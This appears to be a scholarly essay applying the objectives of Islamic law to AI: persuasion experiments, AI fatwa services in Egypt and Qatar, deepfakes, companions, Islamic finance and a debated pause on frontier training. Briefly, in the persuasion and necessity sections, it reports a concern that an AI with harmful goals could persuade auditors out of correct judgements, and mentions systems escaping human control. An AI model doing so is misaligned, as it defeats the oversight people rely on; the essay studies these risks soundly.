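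Surveys provide weaker evidence of harm to the intellect. Mustapha and colleagues, who worry about plagiarism and declining critical thought, questioned 67 students at the University of Malaya and found that 95.5% relied on AI in their studies. That figure also counts students who use AI to find journal articles, so it does not measure either problem.

The experiments show that 15 minutes of easy answers from an AI can make people do worse, and sometimes give up sooner, in the minutes that follow. Participants were paid the same regardless of what they solved, so some may have skipped problems out of annoyance at losing the AI. The experiments don't show lasting damage, and Liu and colleagues acknowledge that nobody knows whether the effect lasts until the next day or whether months of use would make it larger or smaller. For a jurist, this is good evidence against giving pupils instant answers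 to exercises meant to teach them, but weak evidence against adults using AI for tasks they have already mastered.

### Persuasion and manipulation

Hackenburg and colleagues compared AI with human persuaders, including 56 elite debaters, four of them former world champions. The debaters chose the topics, had about eight hours of paid preparation, and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. Each participant rated a policy from 0 to 100 before and after a conversation that typically lasted 14 minutes. Compared with a neutral chat, AI moved opinions by about 13 points, the debaters by 8.3, and ordinary members of the public by 4.7. Among people who had opposed the policy, 48% supported it after talking to AI, compared with 24–34% after talking to humans, depending on the group.

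The researchers then used the AI to coach 43 of the debaters it had beaten, which hardly helped. Slowing the AI down worked much better. It did no better than the debaters when it had to match their pace, writing messages of about 50 words and waiting about a minute and a half before sending each one. It made about 37 checkable claims per conversation at full speed and about 12 at human speed. The number of claims predicted persuasion better than the number of accurate claims did.

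In another experiment, people could give part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Compared with a control group, professional fundraisers raised donations by 6.6 pence and AI raised them by 21.3 pence.

Persuasion is not always manipulation, and jurists can hardly object to people changing their minds for good reasons. The Qur'an asks opponents to produce their proof (2:111). Hackenburg and colleagues cite earlier research in which conversations with AI reduced belief in conspiracy theories, which most people would count as a service to the intellect. Persuasion threatens the intellect when it works without giving people a fair chance to judge the reasons, for instance because the reasons are false or too numerous to consider. The experiments suggest that people are persuaded partly by the number of claims, when they should be persuaded by their quality. A regulator worried about this could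 limit the speed and length of messages from AI campaigners, although people felt they learned less from the slower AI.

The effects also faded. When the researchers contacted participants again five to ten months later, AI's effect on opinions had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the effect of human persuaders was no longer detectable. The researchers also detected no effect on donations after four and a half months. A single conversation therefore does little lasting damage, but many people talk to chatbots every day, and the researchers did not test whether the effects of repeated conversations add up. The participants had also agreed to a paid conversation with a stranger, whereas a campaign would struggle to get most voters' attention for a quarter of an hour.

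### Displaced judgement

People depend on others' judgement for most of what they know, and a Muslim may consult a parent, a doctor or an imam before a hard decision. AI displaces that judgement when people stop asking other people, even if everything it tells them is true. Thaib and colleagues fear this most for consultation (shura) and ijtihad, and AbuTaleb and colleagues raised it as an objection to AI fatwas. The Week's *Artificial intelligence and being* (2026) adds that people invert the proper order of knowledge when they treat AI, which is not accountable, as an authority.

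Displacement would be bad for that reason, but the experiments offer only hints of how much of it is happening. In Hackenburg and colleagues' fundraising study, people rated AI as more empathetic and more enjoyable to talk to than the professional fundraisers. However, they did not know whether they were talking to a machine, and the fundraisers were strangers. A friend or a family doctor might do better. Hackenburg and colleagues also cite a 2026 paper by Landes, Francis and Everett on moral advice from AI, whose title reports that people defer to it, "but not blindly".

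The mechanism Liu and colleagues proposed to explain why people give up on problems could also apply here. Someone used to getting answers within seconds may come to feel that any slower method takes too long. A scholar who wants to hear the whole story and reply a few days later would then seem unhelpful, even if his advice were better. Researchers could test this by giving some participants a chatbot for a year and recording whom all participants consult about important decisions.

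When people turn to AI instead of those they used to trust, the change is harmful only if that trust was deserved. A woman whose relatives give her bad medical advice may be right to ask a chatbot instead. But if the chatbot is wrong, she can't go back and demand an explanation, as she could with an aunt who misled her.

### Hadith criticism as a model for checking AI

AbuTaleb and colleagues propose that Muslims treat what AI produces as early scholars treated unverified reports about the Prophet (hadith). When forged reports spread, especially in cities such as Kufa in Iraq, scholars began to examine the chain of people who had passed on each report. They asked whether each transmitter was honest, had a good memory and could have met the person he claimed to quote. They also compared each report with other versions. AbuTaleb and colleagues call this attitude "disciplined suspicion", in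 which the person who passes on a claim has to prove it.

They connect this with tabayyun, the Qur'anic duty to verify news before acting on it. Mustapha and colleagues make tabayyun the first of five values in a guideline for students. The others are good character, intellect, integrity and awareness of God. They cite al-Shawkani, who understood tabayyun as careful examination and distinguished it from merely taking one's time.

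AbuTaleb and colleagues overdraw the contrast between disciplined suspicion and "calibrated trust", which assumes that a source is reliable and adjusts when it errs. Hadith critics also calibrated their trust to evidence, grading reports as sound, good or weak and giving more credit to transmitters with better records. The verse behind tabayyun (49:6) tells believers to verify news that a wicked person brings, and many jurists inferred that believers may accept a report from an upright person. AbuTaleb and colleagues themselves end by recommending "calibrated skepticism", which describes the critics' practice better.

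Parts of hadith criticism apply well to AI. When a transmitter's memory failed in old age, critics accepted only what he had taught before the decline. Testers could likewise grade each version of a model separately, since companies change their models without telling users. Critics also gave great weight to a report that reached them through many independent chains of transmitters. By that standard, agreement between two chatbots is weak evidence if their developers trained them on the same websites.

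The chain of transmission is harder to reproduce. When a chatbot answers from memory, the answer cannot be traced through a list of named people. If it cites a book, the user can check the quotation against the book, but this does not show whether the ruling fits her case. Hadith critics developed their method mainly to detect false attributions. The user can recognize a misapplied ruling only if she already knows the law she is asking about.

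Ordinary users would also lack the time to check every claim. A typical AI conversation in Hackenburg's experiments lasted 14 minutes and contained 37 claims, which would take over an hour to check at two minutes each. Users could not rely on checking only the claims that seem doubtful, since people in those experiments could barely tell which partners were misleading them. Checking every claim might also make users suspicious of everything, including genuine recordings and honest experts.

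The critics' own practice suggests a more realistic rule. Ahmad ibn Hanbal reportedly said that he was strict about reports on what is lawful or unlawful and lenient about reports that encourage good deeds. A user could likewise check only what she is about to act on or pass on. She would verify the dose of a medicine with a pharmacist but not check the drug's history. This would also give her some practice in judging evidence, which might help against dependence. It would help less against manipulation, because a campaigner can mislead people with carefully selected true facts.

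Most Muslims never examined chains of transmission themselves but relied on specialists, and later on collections such as al-Bukhari's, whose compilers had examined the chains. If hadith criticism is the model for checking AI, specialists should do most of the checking. AbuTaleb and colleagues partly provide for this by calling for a body of scholars, technologists and lawyers to set standards and audit systems. They also want Muslim countries to build their own models, and compare relying on Western ones to accepting a report without checking its chain. A local model might know Arabic or Urdu better, but its answers would need the same checks.

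### When the loss of judgement threatens a necessity

Mustapha and colleagues classify AI as a need, because it makes life easier but societies managed without it. They connect the pursuit of knowledge with the necessities. By that ranking, a university should give up AI wherever it seriously impairs learning. But their test for AI is too crude to apply to knowledge. It would make literacy only a need, since societies also managed for centuries when most people could not read.

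Al-Shatibi counts something as a necessity if its loss leads to disorder, corruption and death, and what meets this test differs between an individual and a society. For an individual, sanity and the ability to tell right from wrong are plainly necessities. The ability to follow an argument or compare two loans is a need, because it spares a person hardship. By this measure, the skills lost in Liu's experiments fall well below a necessity.

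The harm would be greater if a whole society lost the same abilities. Ibn Ashur held in his *Treatise* that disorder in one person's mind does limited damage, while disorder in the minds of a whole community does far more. He was writing about intoxicants, but the point also applies to lost judgement, because courts cannot protect life and property if no judge can tell good evidence from bad. Kamali describes the contract of hire as a need for one person and a necessity for society, which supports ranking judgement the same way.

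A society needs enough doctors, judges, engineers and scholars who can do essential work and notice when a machine has done it wrongly. Jurists have long treated the training of such people as a communal duty. A necessity is therefore at risk when there are too few competent people, even if the average citizen reasons as well as before. Liu and colleagues cite early warnings from medicine, including an observational study of doctors who may lose skill after using AI in colonoscopies and a paper on trainees who may never acquire skills because AI always helps them. The second danger is greater, because once experienced doctors retire, nobody may be left to teach what the trainees missed.

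Some researchers think gradual losses of this kind could end in an existential catastrophe. In the gradual disempowerment scenario, people hand over more and more decisions to AI until they can no longer take them back. Humanity would survive but permanently lose control of its future. Liu and colleagues describe their results as "cognitive evidence" for this hypothesis, which is too strong for experiments that lasted about 15 minutes and tested fractions and reading. Their results do support one early step in the scenario, that people who stop practising a skill may become less willing to try.

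Persuasion could lead to the same outcome faster. Hackenburg and colleagues raise the concern that an AI system with harmful goals might talk its auditors out of a correct judgement. They did not test this, and an expert auditor with colleagues and written procedures should be harder to sway than a participant in an online survey. But if a dangerous enough system did persuade a few auditors, the harm to their judgement would also become a failure to preserve life.

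The evidence supports modest precautions against the loss of human judgement, because a lost skill may take a generation to rebuild. It does not show that any society is close to such a loss. As a precaution, a medical school could have its students make some diagnoses without AI and test them on this skill before they qualify.

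## Religion, lineage and property

Secular writers on AI also worry about deaths and bad reasoning, so considering the preservation of life and intellect rarely reveals dangers that others have missed. Considering religion, lineage and property is more likely to do so. For comparison, *A Shariah Analysis on Artificial Intelligence* (Zulkepli, Muneem and colleagues, 2026) cites a secular list of failures from the public AI Incident Database, with more than 108 entries for November 2025 to January 2026, including fraud, deepfake impersonation, propaganda, harmful content, privacy breaches and technical faults.

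### AI and the interpretation of the Qur'an

Dar al-Ifta, Egypt's official fatwa body, has ruled that Muslims may not rely on applications such as ChatGPT to interpret the Qur'an, according to Aaj TV's *Egypt’s Fatwa Authority rules AI-based Quran interpretation impermissible* (2026). iAfrica reports that Dar al-Ifta objected because these systems do not understand the text and combine material from many sources, some of it contradictory, distorted or written by unqualified people. Dar al-Ifta also objected that no scholar supervises the result and that the accuracy of an answer is hard to verify. In Ata's *Can Muslims use AI to interpret holy Quran?*, Egypt's Grand Mufti, Nazir ‘Ayyad, wants to confine interpretation to people trained in the recognised methods, and he is not quoted as allowing any exceptions.

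The ruling forbids relying on AI "independently or entirely", so it is narrower than the headlines suggest. A student who asks a chatbot about a verse and then checks the answer in a classical commentary is not relying on it entirely.

A companion ruling from Egypt's Dar Al-Ifta, *Using AI applications to obtain fatwas*, permits AI in principle but forbids relying on it for a fatwa. One reason is the risk of errors. Another is that rulings based on custom have to change when the custom does. Al-Qarafi thought that applying such a ruling after the custom had changed was ignorance and violated the consensus of scholars. The muftis conclude that no current application is flexible enough to account for time, place and personal circumstances. This argument would weaken if the technology improved, but the one in ‘Ayyad's *Resolving Family Issues* would not. He points out that a mufti is accountable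 for his ruling and a machine is not, much as AbuTaleb and colleagues argue in the Yaqeen paper.

Egypt's Dar al-Ifta is much more welcoming to AI that recites the Qur'an. In *The use of artificial intelligence in the creation of electronic Mushafs*, it encourages AI-made copies and recitations that help people memorise the text, provided that the competent authorities review them first. The difference is reasonable because recitation follows strict rules of pronunciation, so an expert can check a recording once and approve it for everyone. A chatbot writes a new explanation for each user, and nobody can review them all in advance.

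### Qatar's Fatwa Chat

Qatar's Ministry of Endowments and Islamic Affairs has built its own AI service. Its website Islamweb first let people ask scholars questions over WhatsApp and Telegram, and the scholars either replied or referred them to one of more than 300,000 existing fatwas (Gulf Times, *Ministry of Awqaf launches live fatwa service on Telegram*). The ministry added AI in September 2025 and promised strict scholarly oversight (Qatar News Agency, *Ministry of Awqaf Launches "Live Fatwas" Service on Islamweb*).

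Jassim Al-Ali, a ministry official, presented the service under the name Fatwa Chat at a forum in Doha in July 2026. IslamOnline (2026), which helped organise the forum, reports that the service searches more than 400,000 verified fatwas by meaning and can interpret questions in local dialects. It runs on Fanar, Qatar's national AI platform. When a question is new or complex enough to need ijtihad, the service refers the user to a human mufti.

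Both countries can claim to preserve religion because al-Shatibi gave people two duties towards each necessity, to establish it and to protect it. The Egyptian fatwa protects religion from distortion, and Fatwa Chat helps to establish it by making guidance easier to find. The two policies are also less opposed than they look, because Dar al-Ifta's complaints about unqualified sources and missing oversight apply far more to a general chatbot than to a search of fatwas that scholars have already approved. Dar al-Ifta also has its own app for Muslims abroad, FatwaPro, which produced nearly 3,500 fatwas in 2024.

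However, Fatwa Chat does not fully answer the argument about circumstances, because a stored fatwa was a reply to somebody else, whose circumstances may have been different. Suppose a man writes that he has divorced his wife by text message, and the service finds a fatwa that upheld such a divorce. Many jurists count a written divorce only if the husband intended it, and this man may have sent the message to frighten her. A mufti would ask him what he intended. The service would have to detect that the question needs a human, which is difficult when the question seems simple because he has left out his intention.

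Another problem is that some fatwas are old. Islamweb's fatwas against human-shaped robots, which Ghaly criticised as one-sided, were issued more than a decade ago. If they are still in the database, a search could return them as verified answers, although "verified" would mean only that Islamweb's scholars had issued them. Al-Ali reports that 99% of users are satisfied, but users cannot know whether the fatwa they received fits their case. It would be more informative for muftis to review a sample of conversations and count those that the service should have referred to them.

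A newer Qatari product is harder to reconcile with the Egyptian ruling. Lamari (2026) reports in *Awqaf unveils AI‑assisted Qur’an app* that the ministry's Qur'an app now has an "Intelligent Qur'an Assistant" that explains verses on request. The app also contains the commentaries of al-Tabari, Ibn Kathir and al-Qurtubi. An assistant that only directed readers to the right passage in those books would be little more than an index, but if it composes its own explanations, most of Dar al-Ifta's reasons apply to it, whoever owns the software.

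### What the preservation of religion adds

The preservation of religion covers more than false explanations of verses, which a secular list of AI risks would include under misinformation. 'Ayyad quotes the Qur'an's warning against saying about God what one does not know (7:33). According to a report attributed to the Prophet, whose chain of transmission some scholars doubt, someone who interprets the Qur'an by mere opinion has erred even if he is right. On that view, an AI system could explain a verse correctly and a Muslim could still be wrong to treat its guess as God's meaning. No secular list would count this as a harm, because nobody has been misled or made worse off in this life.

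The same objective can also lead a reviewer to miss a harm that a secular list would include. At the Doha forum, another official from the Qatari ministry presented a system that transcribes Friday sermons and scores them on nine criteria, such as thematic unity, delivery and the authenticity of quotations. He described it as professional development, not monitoring. The system could preserve religion by detecting a forged saying of the Prophet. But a preacher who knows the ministry will score every sermon may also avoid criticising the ministry. Someone used to looking for surveillance would notice this risk sooner than someone looking for false quotations.

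### Lineage, honour and deepfakes

Accusations of illicit sex connect lineage to honour. If people believe a married woman has committed adultery, they may doubt who fathered her children, and her whole family is shamed. The Qur'an prescribes eighty lashes for anyone who accuses a chaste woman without producing four witnesses (24:4). Al-Raysuni therefore includes honour under the preservation of offspring. A pornographic deepfake, a realistic forgery made with AI, can do the same damage as a spoken accusation, and viewers may think they have seen proof.

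Uriawan, Rahman and colleagues, who work in an informatics department at an Islamic university in Indonesia, nevertheless treat honour as a sixth, independent objective in *Preventing AI Deepfake Abuse* (2025). They mention lineage only in passing. They argue that a deepfake made to defame or blackmail someone violates honour directly, and that the resulting trauma, isolation and loss of income also threaten the preservation of life. Honour fits many cases better than lineage does. For example, a forged video of a politician taking a bribe ruins his reputation without casting doubt on anyone's descent.

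Their framework comes from a literature review. They found 44 records, removed duplicates and irrelevant work, and kept ten studies, all published in 2024 or 2025. Judging by the titles, only six of the ten are about deepfakes, and the others deal with AI in Islamic banking, education and Muslim life generally. From these studies they derive three recommendations:

- Indonesia should amend its law on electronic information and transactions to recognise damage to reputation and provide ways to restore it.
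- Developers of generative AI should undergo ethical audits, particularly for bias.
- Schools and religious institutions should teach digital literacy based on trustworthiness and tabayyun, the duty to verify news.

They also want developers to permanently watermark AI-generated content and would give victims a "right to be forgotten" that lets them have the material erased.

The legal proposals are the most useful, since a victim needs the video removed more than she needs its maker to be audited for bias. The emphasis on literacy is less convincing. Uriawan and colleagues attribute most deepfake abuse to weak digital literacy and poor ethical knowledge, but a student who makes a pornographic video of a classmate knows that it is fake. Verification and watermarks help when viewers might believe a forgery, but they do little for the classmate, who is humiliated even if everyone who watches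 the video knows it is fake.

Treating honour as a separate objective makes a practical difference when a video is openly labelled as fake. The classical penalty for slander punishes an accusation, and such a video makes none. A jurist who reasoned only from lineage and the slander rule might therefore find no offence, while one who counts honour as an objective can condemn the video for degrading the person it depicts.

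Neither objective reveals a harm that secular writers have missed, though. Deepfake impersonation is already in the AI Incident Database, and courts in many countries award damages for defamation and distress. Lineage adds attention to relatives, whom a law would overlook if it compensated only the person in the video. Uriawan and colleagues note that women suffer greater stigma in patriarchal communities, and a forged video of a woman can ruin her sister's chance of a marriage or lead a husband to question whether a child is his.

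### AI companions and the family

AI can also affect relations within a family. ‘Ayyad describes a husband who asks a chatbot whether he or his wife is in the right. The Qur'an tells a couple on the verge of separation to appoint an arbiter from each family (4:35), whereas the chatbot receives only one spouse's account. It may declare the marriage invalid, and the husband may act at once. AI companions, which are chatbots designed to act as a friend or romantic partner, would be even less impartial if one spouse had come to love them, though ‘Ayyad does not discuss them.

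Whether AI companions violate the preservation of lineage depends on what lineage means. If it means known descent, they do no harm, because a machine cannot father a child or create doubt about who did. Using one is not equivalent to adultery either, because adultery takes two people, although a jurist could still forbid sexual conversations with a machine on grounds of modesty. If lineage means having offspring, or the family system that Ibn Ashur wanted to protect, companions become a problem when they replace marriage.

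Even then, the objective is not a reason to condemn everyone who uses a companion. Jurists do not oblige every Muslim to marry, and Ibn Taymiyya himself never did. An elderly widower who talks to a companion in the evening does not affect the next generation. A married man who stops confiding in his wife because the machine never disagrees with him neglects her claim on him, and a jurist could object to that without mentioning birth rates. For young single people, the concern is mainly collective, because if millions of them give up looking for a spouse, the community begins to dwindle in the way Ibn Ashur feared.

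To ban AI companions under sadd al-dharai, a jurist would need evidence that they keep people from marrying. Researchers would have to follow users and non-users who were similar at the start and compare how many married, because lonely people are probably more likely both to download a companion and to stay single. Until someone does this, a jurist has better grounds for limiting particular designs, such as a companion that urges its user not to go on a date, than for banning all companions.

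The objective of preserving lineage raises a concern about AI companions that a secular list would probably miss. Secular critics usually look for harm to the user, such as dependence, manipulation or lost privacy, and a contented user who freely prefers a machine to marriage shows none of these. The objective gives a reason to count the loss of the family he might have had, at least when many people make the same choice. Someone who thinks having children is entirely a private matter will not accept that reason.

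### Interest and excessive uncertainty

The classical law on property is far more detailed. Riba is an unlawful gain. Its best-known form is an increase that a lender demands on a loan, and most jurists include ordinary bank interest. The Qur'an permits trade but forbids riba (2:275). The usual explanation is that a trader takes on the risk of owning goods, while a lender is owed his profit whatever happens to the borrower. Gharar is excessive uncertainty about what the parties are exchanging, and a traditional example is the sale of fish that are still in the sea. Jurists tolerate small uncertainties, such as the condition of a house's foundations when the buyer hasn't inspected them.

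AI itself violates neither prohibition. Zulkepli and colleagues, who studied classical texts on contracts alongside recent research, conclude that Islamic banks may use it as a supporting tool. Sharia committee members at Malaysian institutions generally share this view. But the paper also applies the maxim that whatever leads to the unlawful is itself unlawful, so a bank cannot use AI to arrange a forbidden transaction. The software has no legal capacity (ahliyya), so a person or company must answer for every contract it concludes.

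To see what an assessor would check, suppose a bank buys a house for $200,000 and resells it to a customer for $280,000, payable over 15 years. Islamic banks often finance homes this way. The markup is lawful because the bank owns the house it sells, whereas lending the customer $200,000 and demanding $280,000 back would be riba. Now suppose the bank lets an AI system approve customers and complete the sale.

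| What the assessor checks | What would fail |
|---|---|
| Interest | The system records the customer's debt before the bank owns the house |
| Uncertainty | The system keeps changing the price after the customer has signed |
| Legal responsibility | The bank denies liability for a sale that the system made by mistake |
| Consent | The bank uses the customer's phone records without permission |
| Justice | The system rejects reliable customers because of where they live |

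The first check is easy to overlook because the order of two transactions may seem a technical detail to an engineer, but it can turn a sale into a loan at interest. Any secular regulator would recognise the last two. Zulkepli and colleagues see a benefit as well as a danger in them, because data on phone use and utility payments can help people with little credit history get finance.

The use of opaque software does not necessarily introduce gharar into a sale. If a customer knows which house she is buying, its price and the payment dates, the sale is certain enough, even if nobody can explain why the system approved her. An applicant the system rejected may have a complaint about justice, but he has no contract that could contain gharar.

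AI can also check whether an investment is lawful. Wahed, an Islamic investment company based in New York, has announced a tool that Qatar's endowments authority will use to screen shares on the country's stock exchange. Its planned features include analysis of financial ratios and a record of each company's past compliance. Under one widely used standard, investors must avoid a company whose interest-bearing debt exceeds 30% of its market value. A company worth $100 million with $25 million of such debt passes. If its share price falls by 20%, the debt rises to about 31% of its value and the company no longer passes, even though it has borrowed nothing more. Software can detect this within seconds, but selling the shares automatically just after a fall might lose money that belongs to a charity. A jurist has to decide how long the authority may keep the shares.

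Riba is the clearest case of a harm that a secular list would omit. An AI lender might explain its decisions, protect its customers' data, treat everyone fairly and charge a willing borrower 4% interest. A secular assessor would probably recommend it as a model for other lenders, but most jurists would forbid Muslims to use it. The difference is smaller for gharar, because consumer law also requires clear prices and terms.

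### Job loss and concentrated ownership

An AI system can pass all five checks and still put thousands of bank clerks out of work. *Financial applications of artificial intelligence* (2024), a book chapter on Islamic finance, separates questions of fiqh from a broader view that uses the objectives to weigh the overall good and harm such systems do. Zulkepli and colleagues barely take that broader view. They mention "socio-economic disruption" as a risk to address before accepting AI's benefits, but do not discuss it further.

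The objective of preserving property extends to mass unemployment, because al-Shatibi's duty to establish each necessity covers work and trade. Punishing theft and unfair contracts would not address job loss, since a clerk owns the wages she has earned but not her job, and an employer who ends her contract lawfully has taken nothing from her. The duty falls mainly on the community and the state, because no single employer who buys software has wronged anyone. Under the ranks of interest, a former clerk who can no longer afford food lacks a necessity, while one who has to accept a worse job suffers a hardship, so public money should go to the first before the second.

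Concentrated ownership is more difficult, because the owners' wealth is property that the law protects, and jurists set no upper limit on lawful wealth. But the Qur'an explains one rule for sharing out public revenue by saying that wealth should not circulate only among the rich (59:7), and Ibn Ashur counted the circulation of wealth among the law's purposes. Umar's refusal to divide the farmland of Iraq is a precedent for keeping a productive asset in public hands. It would support a government that bought shares in AI companies for its citizens, but not one that seized them, since Umar was dealing with conquered land, not a business that someone had built.

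The traditional remedy, the alms tax (zakat), would do little to slow the concentration of wealth. The standard rate on money is 2.5% a year, so an owner whose fortune grows by 10% is still about 7% richer after paying. Classical jurists also exempted the tools of a trade, which suited carpenters and weavers. For an AI company, the exemption would cover the data centres that make up much of its capital. Al-Qaradawi faced the same problem with factories and proposed taxing their income like a harvest, at 5% or 10%. A jurist could extend his proposal to data centres, but it would redistribute only some of their income, not their ownership.

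Secular economists already worry about unemployment and monopoly, so the objective does not reveal a new harm. It does give a Muslim government a religious reason to act on both, and the verse on circulation supports that reason better than the rules on theft do.

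## Conflicts between the objectives, and whether they settle anything

A government that slows automation to protect its clerks' jobs may also slow the search for new medicines. When two of the five necessities conflict like this, jurists can turn to their ranking, but they disagree about the order.

### Religion first or life first

Al-Ghazali put religion first, followed by life, intellect, offspring and property. Al-Amidi agreed about religion and life but moved offspring ahead of intellect. According to *Arrangement Of Dharûriyyât In The Works Concerning Maksıdides-Sheria*, a Turkish study, al-Amidi's order prevails. But al-Baydawi, another medieval jurist, put life before religion, and Ibn Taymiyya listed religion last, after life, property, honour and intellect. Few jurists explained their order, so some may not have meant it as a ranking.

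Al-Shatibi gave reasons for putting religion first. Padela explains that al-Shatibi looked for commands that allow people to lose their lives, and inferred that whatever justified the loss had to matter more than life. His examples were fighting unbelievers and executing apostates, both of which he thought protected religion. He also argued that people's interests in this world serve their interests in the next. This second argument is now stronger, because a Muslim who rejects the execution of apostates cannot use one of the two examples.

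Jurists on the other side cite rulings in which life takes priority over religion. A Muslim threatened with death may renounce Islam aloud if he keeps his faith inwardly. A starving person may eat pork, and someone at prayer may break off to save a person from drowning. They add that God, unlike people, is not harmed when others neglect their duties to him. Al-Amidi replied that such concessions affect only the branches of religion and leave its root intact. A traveller who skips the fast, for example, has to make up the days later.

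Some scholars reconcile the two views by putting life first for individuals and religion first for the community. Padela also puts religion first for the community but would let individuals choose, because the law permits a threatened Muslim to renounce Islam aloud but does not require it. A national AI policy affects the whole community, so religion would come first under either version.

Which objective a jurist ranks first matters less than it seems to. Suppose a health ministry offers diabetics a chatbot that tells them whether they can safely fast in Ramadan. It prevents 300 deaths a year, but people get used to asking it about fasting instead of their imam, and later bring it their other religious questions. A jurist who puts life first would approve the chatbot. One who puts religion first can approve it too, on al-Amidi's distinction, because the imam's influence is at most a branch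 of religion and the law already excuses sick people from fasting.

The two jurists would disagree only if the chatbot threatened the root of the religion, for instance if the community eventually had no scholars left who could correct its beliefs. The jurist who puts religion first would then have to accept 300 deaths a year to prevent that, something few health ministries would do. He would also need evidence that a chatbot about fasting could have that effect.

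Padela would rather remove conflicts of this kind than rank the goods involved. His examples are surgical techniques that avoid blood transfusions, developed partly for Jehovah's Witnesses, and vaccines made without pork ingredients. Similarly, the ministry could have its chatbot explain the medical danger and pass the religious question to a mufti on call. That would cost more, but the ministry would no longer need to decide which order is correct.

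### A brain-dead pregnant woman

Padela tests how well the objectives settle a hard case by applying several modern frameworks to the case of a woman declared brain-dead 19 weeks into her pregnancy. Her physician and husband have to decide whether to continue life support. A fetus cannot survive outside the womb until about 22 to 26 weeks. About a quarter of babies born at 23 weeks in a modern hospital live to go home, and about three-quarters of those born at 25 weeks do. The doctors would therefore have to keep her body working for several weeks to give the child a good chance.

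| Framework | Goods to preserve | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Kasule | The capacity to worship, life, the ability to have children, mental health, society's wealth | Continue, because life and offspring outrank the cost |
| Attia | Above all life, including the sanctity of the body | Probably continue, although the treatment violates her body |
| Ramadan | An Islamic understanding of life and death, and the common good | Unclear |
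| Al-Shatibi's original definitions | The minimum needed for life, such as food, clothing and shelter, and the ability to have children | Continue, because the hospital can provide the minimum |

Padela reached these results by applying the frameworks himself, and their creators might have applied them differently. Three of the four frameworks support the same treatment, but for different reasons. Kasule's framework ranks the objectives. The woman can no longer worship or recover her mental health, so only life, offspring and money are left to compare, and money comes last. Under Attia's framework, the conflict arises within a single objective, because the ventilator and feeding tubes that protect the woman's life also violate the sanctity of her body. Ranking the five objectives therefore cannot resolve it.

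Ramadan wants scholars to find the Islamic understanding of death in both scripture and science. Scripture teaches that the soul leaves the body at death but does not settle which physical signs show this. Doctors can describe the state of the pregnant woman's brain, but jurists disagree about whether that state counts as death, which is partly a moral question. It is also unclear what would serve the common good, since society might gain a citizen but would have to treat the woman as an incubator.

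The sharper disagreement is between these frameworks and established fiqh. Several international councils of jurists allow doctors to withdraw life support after brain death, and so do some scholars who think the patient is still alive. The four Sunni schools generally consider medical treatment obligatory only if it is sure to save the patient. Jurists also object to invasive treatment when they see no prospect of a good outcome. Padela finds no comparable limit in the frameworks, which require treatment that can cost thousands of dollars a day and greatly strain the family. The councils' general permission may not apply to a pregnant patient, however, because withdrawing support would also end the life of the fetus.

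### The case for building AI faster

A duty to preserve life with no stated limit can also justify building AI as fast as possible. According to Padela, Attia makes treating infectious disease obligatory because the disease is a mortal danger to humanity. If AI could find new antibiotics years sooner, delay would fail to preserve life. An AI tutor could serve the intellect by teaching mathematics in a village that cannot attract a teacher. Economic growth from AI would add to people's property, and in poor countries it would also pay for clinics. Kamali counts scientific research among the objectives, which gives supporters of rapid development another argument.

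These arguments support using AI more strongly than they support building more powerful systems. A tutor based on an existing model may be good enough to teach fractions. The duty also depends on whose definition of life a jurist adopts. Padela thinks a particular kind of healthcare system is obligatory under al-Shatibi's original definitions only if people's existence depends on it. By that standard, building AI faster would be permissible, and perhaps admirable, but not a duty.

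The definition of property also matters. Jurists traditionally defined it as what a person owns, whereas Kasule defines it as the wealth of society. If automation makes an economy 5% larger but leaves many clerks poorer, it preserves property in Kasule's sense but damages the clerks' property in the traditional sense. A jurist who wants rapid development therefore has a reason to prefer Kasule's definition, and he should justify it on grounds other than the result it gives.

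### Two briefs on a pause

The dispute is clearest over training models more capable than any that exist. Suppose every government with large data centres is considering a two-year halt to such training. People could still use existing models, and researchers could still study how to make AI safe.

A jurist who supports the pause would begin with the preservation of life. More capable systems might escape human control and kill everyone, and nobody can yet guarantee that they won't. A ruler has to act in the public interest and may block a permitted activity that leads to grave harm. The pause would do relatively little harm, because hospitals and schools would keep the AI they have. Researchers could make up most of the lost work later, as a traveller makes up a missed fast, whereas extinction would be irreversible. The pause would also give courts and schools time to adapt, and Muslim scholars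 could offer guidance before people formed new habits, which AbuTaleb and colleagues think scholars failed to do with social media.

An opponent of the pause would also begin with life. Someone who dies waiting for a new drug cannot make up the two years lost to a pause, and such deaths are far more certain than extinction. Since the International Islamic Fiqh Academy treats AI as permissible by default, the supporter has to prove his case, including that the pause would work. Some governments might train models in secret. If only careful developers stopped, careless ones would take the lead and everyone would be in more danger. Many Muslim countries would remain dependent on foreign companies, whose models were trained on largely Western texts about Islam. Slower growth would hurt the poorest people most, since extra income can mean they have enough to eat.

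| Where they part | Supporter | Opponent | Kind of disagreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Would developers stop? | Yes, because inspectors can monitor large data centres | Some would continue in secret | Fact |
| Would two years make AI safer? | Yes, researchers would find better methods of control | No, they need the new systems in order to study them | Fact |
| How many patients would die waiting? | Few, because hospitals keep existing AI | Many, because only new models would find some cures | Fact |
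| How probable is a catastrophe? | Probable enough to take seriously | Too improbable to guide policy | Likelihood |
| How probable must it be to justify a halt? | Less than for ordinary harms, because it would kill everyone | As probable as any other harm | Likelihood |
| What rank does the lost growth have? | A need for most people | A necessity for the poorest | Rank |
| What rank does independence from foreign AI have? | A need | A necessity, because religion depends on it | Rank |

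Neither jurist denies that life outranks property or that extinction would be terrible. They could agree on how to rank all the objectives and still reach opposite verdicts, because one expects developers to cheat. Ranking religion first would not settle their dispute either, since the supporter can say that Islam needs living Muslims, and the opponent can say that it needs Muslims who do not depend on foreign machines.

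The case for the pause depends heavily on whether it would work, as a rough calculation shows. Suppose the delay would cause 2 million deaths and a catastrophe would kill 8 billion people. Counting only expected deaths, the pause would be justified if it lowered the probability of catastrophe by more than 0.025 percentage points, or one in 4,000. If the danger is real, a pause that developers obeyed and researchers used well could plausibly do that. A pause that developers evaded would not, however great the danger, and might make the catastrophe more likely. The opponent's best argument is therefore that the pause would be hard to enforce. His argument from certain deaths is weaker, unless he can also defend the view that even a harm this large must be highly likely before it justifies a pause.

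The opponent's point about poverty is more serious for a family that cannot afford food, but a two-year halt to frontier training would not take away the tools the family already uses. Governments could also compensate poor countries for lost growth. The supporter's case is stronger than the opponent's if inspectors can verify that developers have stopped, and weaker if they can't.

### The charge that the objectives justify anything

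Critics could say that both jurists decided what they wanted before they consulted the objectives. Even Kamali, who supports the theory, complains, according to Padela, that professionals and policymakers pay lip service to the objectives to justify programmes they already favour. Hallaq, in *Maqāṣid and the Challenges of Modernity*, writes that some reformers want to restore the sharia using foundational concepts that bear little or no resemblance to premodern ones.

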